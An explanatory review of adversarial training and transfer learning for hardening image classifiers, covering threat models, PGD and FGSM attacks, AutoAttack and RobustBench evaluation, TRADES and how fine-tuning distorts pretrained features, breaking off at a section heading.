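# Adversarial training and transfer learning for robust models: gains, costs and transfer to new tasks

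## What it means to harden a model, and how robustness is measured

Hardening a machine-learning model means changing it, or how developers build it, so that it keeps working when its inputs change. Two of the main methods are adversarial training and transfer learning. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs altered to make it fail. In transfer learning, they take a model already trained on other data and adapt it to a new task. Researchers have studied both mostly on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture.

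An ordinary image classifier can be accurate on unaltered photographs and still fail when they are changed slightly. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested one that labelled 95.01% of unaltered photographs correctly. They shifted the colour values of the pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, choosing the shifts to push the classifier towards a wrong label. A person would hardly notice the changes, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.00%. A classifier that had undergone adversarial training scored 45.84% under the same attack, but its accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 87.25%, about eight points lower than the ordinary classifier's.

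Those photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but divided into 100 classes, which makes the task harder. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Robustness to an attacker and robustness to a shift

A claim that a model is robust needs to specify what it is robust to. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) define a model as robust if a stated range of input changes does not push its performance below a stated tolerance. The tolerance depends on the application, since a spam filter can tolerate a larger drop in performance than a system that supports medical decisions.

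The changes may come from an attacker who designs them to cause an error, or from a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data met in use that no attacker has made. For example, snow may cover a road sign, or a hospital may buy a different scanner. An attacker looks for the worst change for each input, so the relevant figure is the model's worst-case accuracy. Distribution shifts aren't chosen to make the model fail, so researchers usually average its accuracy over many shifted images.

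A model can be robust to shifts in the kind of image it sees and still have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images from the web paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other sets of natural images. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of CLIP for both kinds of robustness. One version scored 77.82% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, compared with 50.89% for a standard ImageNet model of the same architecture. Under a multi-step attack that could change each colour value by at most 8/255, that version of CLIP scored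 0% and the standard model scored below 1%. Wang and colleagues also suspect that part of CLIP's advantage on shifted images comes from overlap between its training data and the test sets.

Models hardened against attacks can also do worse on difficult unmodified photographs. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested "robust CLIP", a family of CLIP models that had undergone adversarial training after their original training. They used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong and people get right about 90% of the time. Robust CLIP scored 34.17%, worse than ordinary CLIP. The study compared six robust models with three ordinary ones, so it does not isolate how much of the difference the adversarial training caused.

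Adversarial training may harm a model's performance on new data by making it rely more on spurious features, such as a background that happens to accompany an object in the training photographs. The harm appears when that association no longer holds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed this increased reliance in theory and in experiments for some kinds of attack. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes adversarial training as helping against other shifts, including noise and many kinds of blur, but making models worse in fog and at altered contrast.

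### Threat models and budgets

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights. In a black-box threat model, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attackers, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can.

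The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. Applying it requires a way to measure the size of a change, and most papers use one of two measures.

The ℓ∞ measure ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single colour value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) in a CIFAR image by up to that amount at once.

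The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance, found by squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. Researchers put the colour values on a scale from 0 to 1 and commonly set the budget at 0.5, which permits a few large changes or many tiny ones. An attacker who changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 uses the whole budget, because √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The same alteration measures 0.4 under ℓ∞, nearly thirteen times the 8/255 limit. If the attacker instead spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly over a CIFAR image, each value can move by only about 2.3/255, whereas the ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by up to 8/255.

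Finding the alteration is then an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $p$ is 2 or ∞, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label.

Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label stays the same, as when a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. The budgets are convenient and easy to compare, but they exclude much of what a real attacker could do, such as putting a sticker on a road sign or photographing an object from an odd angle. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call resistance to small ℓp changes a necessary but insufficient form of robustness. That seems right, and it limits what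 scores on the following tests can establish.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the trouble with weak attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every alteration the attacker's budget permits.

Computing a large model's exact robust accuracy is impractical because, as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers can't check every permitted alteration, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly and an attack finds a damaging alteration for 35 of those 90. The model's robust accuracy is then *at most* 55%, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of the remaining 55. The reported number therefore depends on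 the skill of the attacker, who is often also the person proposing the defence. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no alteration within the budget can succeed on certain inputs, but this bound is often far too low.

Early attempts to measure robustness went badly wrong. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value slightly to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps in that direction and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. If a defence makes the gradient unreliable, PGD fails to find damaging alterations that still exist nearby, so the model looks robust.

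In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model its inventors had chosen. Some of the defences passed the image through a cleaning filter with no usable gradient. To attack these, they ran the filter as usual to get the classifier's output, but treated the filter as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This approximation was good enough for the attack because a cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

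The same researchers listed warning signs of a bad test. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture, so an attack that fails under those conditions is faulty. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is equally suspicious.

A test can also fail when the defence is not unusual. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and others to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same but makes the classifier appear almost perfectly confident. The computed gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD can't use it to find an attack. The developers of one model in the study had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack, but it kept 89.48% against a PGD variant that used cross-entropy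 and 0.00% against a variant with a different loss.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradient, so a spoiled gradient doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

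Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose defences don't use randomness and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. These results are a good reason to distrust robustness figures from before 2020 unless someone has since retested the model.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on the submitted models themselves instead of relying on the inventors' figures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on its four tracks:

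| Images | Measure | Budget (ε) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks give untrustworthy results on them. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that qualify. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more failures than the gradient-based attacks before it.

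A fixed test, even one that issues warnings, also cannot replace adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. The maintainers of RobustBench treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and they invite outsiders to submit better attacks so that they can list the best known robustness figure for each model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which grades the attacks themselves by how close each comes to the best result from many attacks combined.

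*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and finds that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly to large models and protects poorly against threat models other than the one used in training.

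### Where the two methods fit

Ben Braiek and Khomh group methods for improving robustness by the stage at which developers apply them. Data-centric methods change the training data, for example by correcting an unbalanced sample or adding rotated and darkened copies of images. Post-training methods work on a trained model, for example by removing some of its connections, repairing particular weights, or combining it with other models. Adversarial training and transfer learning are model-centric methods, which change how the model learns or the weights it starts from.

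Adversarial training overlaps with data augmentation because it also feeds altered images to the model. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe it as bridging the gap between data augmentation and the optimisation of the model. A developer can prepare rotated photographs in advance without knowing anything about the model, but adversarial alterations depend on the model's current weights, so the training procedure has to compute new ones as the weights change.

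In this literature, "transfer" can also refer to transfer attacks, which are unrelated to transfer learning. An attacker who can't see a model's weights can build or download a similar model, alter inputs to cause errors in it, and then use those inputs against the target. In tests by Wang and colleagues, such attacks were much weaker than direct ones. The version of CLIP that scored 0% under multi-step white-box attack scored about 63% to 65% when the altered images came from a substitute model. Croce and colleagues found that altered images transferred well between ordinary models, but poorly from robust models to ordinary ones.

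## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training makes the attacker's search for a damaging change part of the training process. In ordinary training, developers adjust a model's weights to lower its average loss on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

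The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the previous section, finding the change $\delta$ to an image $x$, with correct label $y$, that raises the loss $L$ the most. The set $S$ contains every change the threat model allows. The classifier $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels the classifier should handle, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, which developers estimate from their training set. The developer looks for the weights that minimize this average worst-case loss. If $S$ contained only the zero change, the formula would describe ordinary training.

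### One training step

Developers can't solve the whole problem at once, so they alternate between attacking the model and updating it. Each step starts with a batch of training images, often 128. The training program holds the weights fixed and searches for the most damaging allowed change to each image. It then computes the loss on the altered images using the original labels, so an altered image of a cat is still labeled a cat. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The program discards the altered images, which were the most damaging only for the old weights, and takes the next batch.

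The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this. When its conditions hold, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case input. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the conditions fail for real networks, whose loss functions have kinks and whose worst-case inputs can only be approximated. They relied instead on observing that the loss on altered images fell steadily during their training runs.

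*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that calculating the model's update requires an optimal solution to the attacker's problem, and describes a case where a worse solution gives a gradient of zero, so training stalls. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that even an update based on a true worst case can raise the worst-case loss. For example, if two changes to a picture of a cat are equally damaging, one pushing the classifier towards "dog" and the other towards "deer", an update that counters the first may make the second more damaging. One proposed remedy is to combine the gradients from several altered versions of each image.

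### The exact answer for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Such a classifier multiplies each value in the input $x$ by a weight from $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example with correct label $y$ is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

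A change $\delta$ alters the margin by $y(w_1\delta_1+w_2\delta_2+\dots)$. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε, so the best strategy is to make every term as negative as possible. The attacker does this by setting $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ for each input value. The lowest margin the attacker can reach is therefore

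$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Take a classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and $b=0$, and an input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) whose correct label is +1. The attacker lowers the first and third values, which have positive weights, and raises the second:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Unaltered input | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Worst input at ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
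| Worst input at ε = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the attacker removes 0.35 from the margin at ε = 0.1 and 1.4 at ε = 0.4. The prediction flips once ε passes 1.2/3.5, or about 0.34.

This sum makes it risky to rely on many small weights. For example, suppose one classifier uses a single input value of 1 with a weight of 1, and another uses a hundred values of 0.1, each with a weight of 0.1. Both have a margin of 1. At ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first margin to 0.9 and the second to 0, because the hundred small weights add up to 10.

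In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes can fool image classifiers because their effects add up across many pixel values. If a linear classifier gives each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values a weight of plus or minus 0.01, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the weighted sum by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the sum by less than 0.02. In one of their tests, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images. When they let each pixel change by a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%.

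Adversarial training of a linear classifier puts the lowered margin into the loss. With the usual logistic loss, the developer minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

In adversarial training, increasing the size of a weight raises the margin to the extent that the input value agrees with the label, but it also lets the attacker reduce the margin by a further ε for each unit of weight. If the agreement averages less than ε over the images that still contribute much to the loss, training pushes the weight towards zero, even if the input value would have improved clean accuracy.

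The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the loss as a penalty. However, the adversarial penalty is subtracted from the margin, so it fades on examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin, while the L1 penalty stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods on neural networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error stuck above 5%.

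A different type of attack budget penalises different weights. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε times the straight-line length of the weight vector, which follows from a general rule for such attacks that Zhao (2026) derives in *From Approximation to Emergence*. In the worked example that length is about 2.29, so an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.4 can lower the margin only to 0.28, which is not enough to flip the prediction.

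### Approximating the search in a deep network

A deep network has no such formula, because its loss is a curved function of the input and can have many separate peaks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear near the image and takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

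The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ for each colour value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. The program then clips any values outside the valid range of 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but it can miss the worst case for a deep network because the gradient can change direction well before the step reaches the edge of the budget.

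PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection handles each colour value separately. With a budget of 8, a red value that started at 120 cannot exceed 128, so if a step of 2 takes it from 127 to 129, the projection sets it back to 128.

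The step size has to suit the budget and the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8. A value that starts at the centre of its range can reach the edge in four steps, which leaves three to turn back if the gradient changes sign. Seven steps of 0.5 would cover less than half that distance.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different peaks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran only one search per image in each training step, but the search started from a new point on every pass through the training set.

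"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, to check whether it was missing changes that would raise the loss much more. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar. The paper conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also withstand any other attack that uses only gradients. The similar losses were good evidence that PGD is suitable for training, but PGD later failed as a test of robustness, which led to AutoAttack, so its results can't be taken as the worst case.

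Their own CIFAR-10 network became less accurate as the search got stronger. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Wong (2022) writes in the lecture notes *Robust Learning* that the attack used in training only has to be strong enough, while the attack used for testing should be very strong.

### From a costly search to a standard method

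In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that barely visible changes to images could make neural networks misclassify them. They used a general-purpose optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded on every image they tried. To improve accuracy on ordinary images, they also trained a small MNIST network on a mixture of original and altered examples, continually replacing some of the altered ones. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with weight decay alone. The improvement appeared only when they altered the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as its inputs. The search was slow, which made larger experiments difficult.

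FGSM removed that obstacle because it needs only one gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that weighted each original image and its FGSM version equally. On MNIST, this cut the error rate under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This result supports the linear explanation, in which random changes cancel out and coordinated ones add up.

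Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They altered half the images in each batch of 32, using a one-step attack that pushed each image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. Against that attack, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.8 points. But when they repeated the attack in small steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Training on multi-step attacks did not help in their experiments, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

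Kurakin and colleagues also found that high accuracy against FGSM can be misleading. Some networks trained on FGSM images classified altered images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. One-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

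Mądry and colleagues then succeeded with multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They replaced every training image with its PGD version and used larger networks. Network size mattered because a classifier needs a more complicated boundary to separate whole neighbourhoods of images than to separate the images themselves. Their smallest networks gave the same label to every image when trained against PGD, although the same networks worked with ordinary training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) brought PGD training to ImageNet using 53 machines in parallel, since every step of the attack requires another full backward pass through the network.

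The core procedure has changed little since then. A leading recipe from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same min-max objective and 10 PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. It differs mainly in its training data, which include artificially generated images, and its loss function, TRADES.

### TRADES

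TRADES gives developers a way to choose how much clean accuracy to exchange for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs it gets wrong when an attacker may alter them:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a model mislabels 10 of 100 photographs and an attacker can make it mislabel another 35, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 35% and the robust error is 45%.

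Neither error can be minimised directly, because each is a count that jumps when a label flips and gives no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound that uses smooth losses instead, and built the training loss from it. In the notation that became common, and that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses, the loss for one image is

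$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far the classifier's probabilities for the altered image are from those for the original, and it is zero when they are the same. Minimising this term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The number β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets the weight of the second term.

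Unlike the search in Mądry and colleagues' method, the inner search therefore looks for the change that moves the classifier's output furthest from its output on the original image, regardless of the correct label. This means developers can apply the second term to images without labels. The search can't begin at the original image, because the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise before the first PGD step.

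To measure the effect of β, they trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different values and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off worsens as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by about 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by more than 5. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

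With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under the same PGD test. TRADES was more than nine points more accurate under attack but about 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. Both PGD figures are upper limits on robust accuracy.

### What the procedure does not guarantee

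In principle, a very small value of the min-max objective would rule out successful attacks, because the maximum covers every allowed change. In the linear example, the worst-case margin of 0.85 at ε = 0.1 proves that no allowed change can flip the label. In a deep network, however, a low training loss may mean only that the PGD search was too weak to find the worst-case change.

Developers who need a proof of robustness can train the network by replacing the inner maximum with a computable upper bound. One way to get this bound is to work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take under any allowed change. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A large enough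 majority guarantees, with high probability, that the vote would stay the same for every small ℓ2 change. According to Wong's notes, provable defences always lose some performance, and adversarial training is generally faster and more accurate.

Success on the training images also doesn't guarantee success on new ones. Wong describes robust overfitting, in which adversarial training for too long makes a model less robust on test images, even in settings where longer ordinary training isn't harmful.

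The protection also depends on the threat model used in training, so robustness to other kinds of attack has to be tested separately. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to changes of that size, so they drew a new budget at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as giving good robustness in practice "at least when evaluated against" the kind of change used in training.

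Attackers may add examples to the training data that teach the model a backdoor, so that a particular pattern in an image triggers a label of their choice. Zhao warns that adversarial training can make a classifier stable against small changes to each image without detecting such a backdoor.

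## How transfer learning is used to harden a model

Transfer learning has two stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on a large, general dataset, such as ImageNet or images from the web. In adaptation, they adjust it to a new task, usually with much less data. The pre-trained part, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A small final layer, called the head, turns the features into a label. A new task has its own labels, so developers normally discard the old head and start a new one with random or zero weights.

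Reusing a backbone usually raises accuracy, but the gain may not hold on shifted data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, cite a network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94% to 98% with ImageNet pre-training. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, such a network scored only 82% on STL, another small-image dataset with nearly the same classes.

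### What adaptation changes

In linear probing, developers freeze the backbone and train only the head. In full fine-tuning, they update every weight. Parameter-efficient methods fall in between, and Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, describe several that also train a new head:

- Adapters are small modules that developers insert into the frozen backbone. Each one compresses the features into a shorter list, applies a non-linear function and expands them again.
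- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds a correction to a frozen weight matrix in the form of a product of two narrow matrices. A full update to a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 numbers, while a LoRA update of rank 8 has 12,288 (2 × 768 × 8).
- Bias-only tuning trains the constants that layers add to their outputs and leaves the weight matrices alone.

### Four routes to a robust model

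Developers can use ordinary or adversarial training at either stage, which gives four routes:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Robustness it aims at | Where the expense falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Distribution shift, through broad pre-training data | Pre-training, which one developer can do for many users |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | Attacks, learned on the new task | Each new task, because every training step includes an attack |
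| Adversarial | Ordinary | Attacks, inherited from the backbone | Pre-training, where the attacks run on a large dataset |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Attacks, inherited and then reinforced on the new task | Both stages |

Ordinary training at both stages offers little protection against an attacker. CLIP, for example, scored 0% under a multi-step attack. Adversarial fine-tuning uses the same min-max objective as adversarial training from scratch, but the developer may update only some of the weights. Freezing the backbone saves less computation than in ordinary training. In ordinary linear probing, a developer can compute each image's features once and reuse them, but adversarial linear probing keeps changing the images, so every attack step needs another pass through the whole backbone.

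The effect of adversarial fine-tuning also depends on how the model was pre-trained. Hua and colleagues found that parameter-efficient methods gave much weaker robustness on an ordinary backbone than on an adversarially pre-trained one, even when both were adversarially fine-tuned.

### Why pre-training might harden a model

One reason is the breadth of the pretraining data. Suppose a developer has only sketches of apples and elephants but expects users to submit photographs. A backbone trained on both kinds of picture may have features that work for both, so a head trained on the sketches can also work on the photographs. In their theory, Kumar and colleagues assume that the backbone's features suit both the new training data and the shifted data.

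Pre-training may also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the labels in a small dataset but are easy to disturb. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) proposed that features from pre-training are harder to attack and that fine-tuning gradually adds fragile ones. They tracked 231 models during fine-tuning, using PGD with a budget of only 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps.

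That pattern fits the shortcut explanation, although the experiment did not identify which features the models had learned. The supporting calculation is less convincing because it assumes full fine-tuning lets the model combine twice as many fragile features. In the linear model used for the calculation, full fine-tuning only doubles the weights on the same features, which changes none of the predicted labels.

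A third possible benefit is that good features need little change, so a small dataset is enough to adapt them. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a simplified network whose backbone already has $m$ of the $m+1$ features that a task requires. They proved that fine-tuning can find the missing feature with a number of examples proportional to $d$, the number of input values, regardless of $m$. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of $m\times d$ examples. The proof assumes that $d$ is large compared with $m^2$, that the features are at right angles to one another, and that the head learns much faster than the backbone.

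### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, in which a backbone $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and a head $v$ combines them into the output $v^\top Bx$. Full fine-tuning then goes wrong as follows:

1. The new head starts with random or zero weights, so the outputs are wrong even if the features are perfect.
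2. Training corrects the error by changing the head and the backbone at the same time.
3. The backbone changes only along directions present in the new training data. For one example with correct output $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is $-2(y-v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, $x^\top u=0$ and the features for $u$ stay as they were.
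4. The head settles on weights that suit the changed features. On shifted data, it also has to work with the unchanged ones, and the two no longer match.

For example, suppose each input has two values and the correct output is their sum. The backbone computes a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and pre-training has set its weights to the ideal values, (1, 1). The head multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0. The new training set contains only the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 1.

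Full fine-tuning raises both $v$ and $b_1$ until their product is 1, but $b_2$ receives no gradient. If both layers learn at the same rate in very small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1, which determines where training ends:

| | Head $v$ | Backbone weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probing | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
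| Full fine-tuning | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 1 | 0.79 |

Stopping early would not help, because the output for (0, 1) equals $v$, which climbs from 0 and never passes 0.79.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general result for linear networks. As the pre-trained features approach perfection, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning at every point in training. The result requires the shifted data to contain directions missing from the training data. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on data like the training set, because it can correct the features.

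### Linear probing first, then fine-tuning

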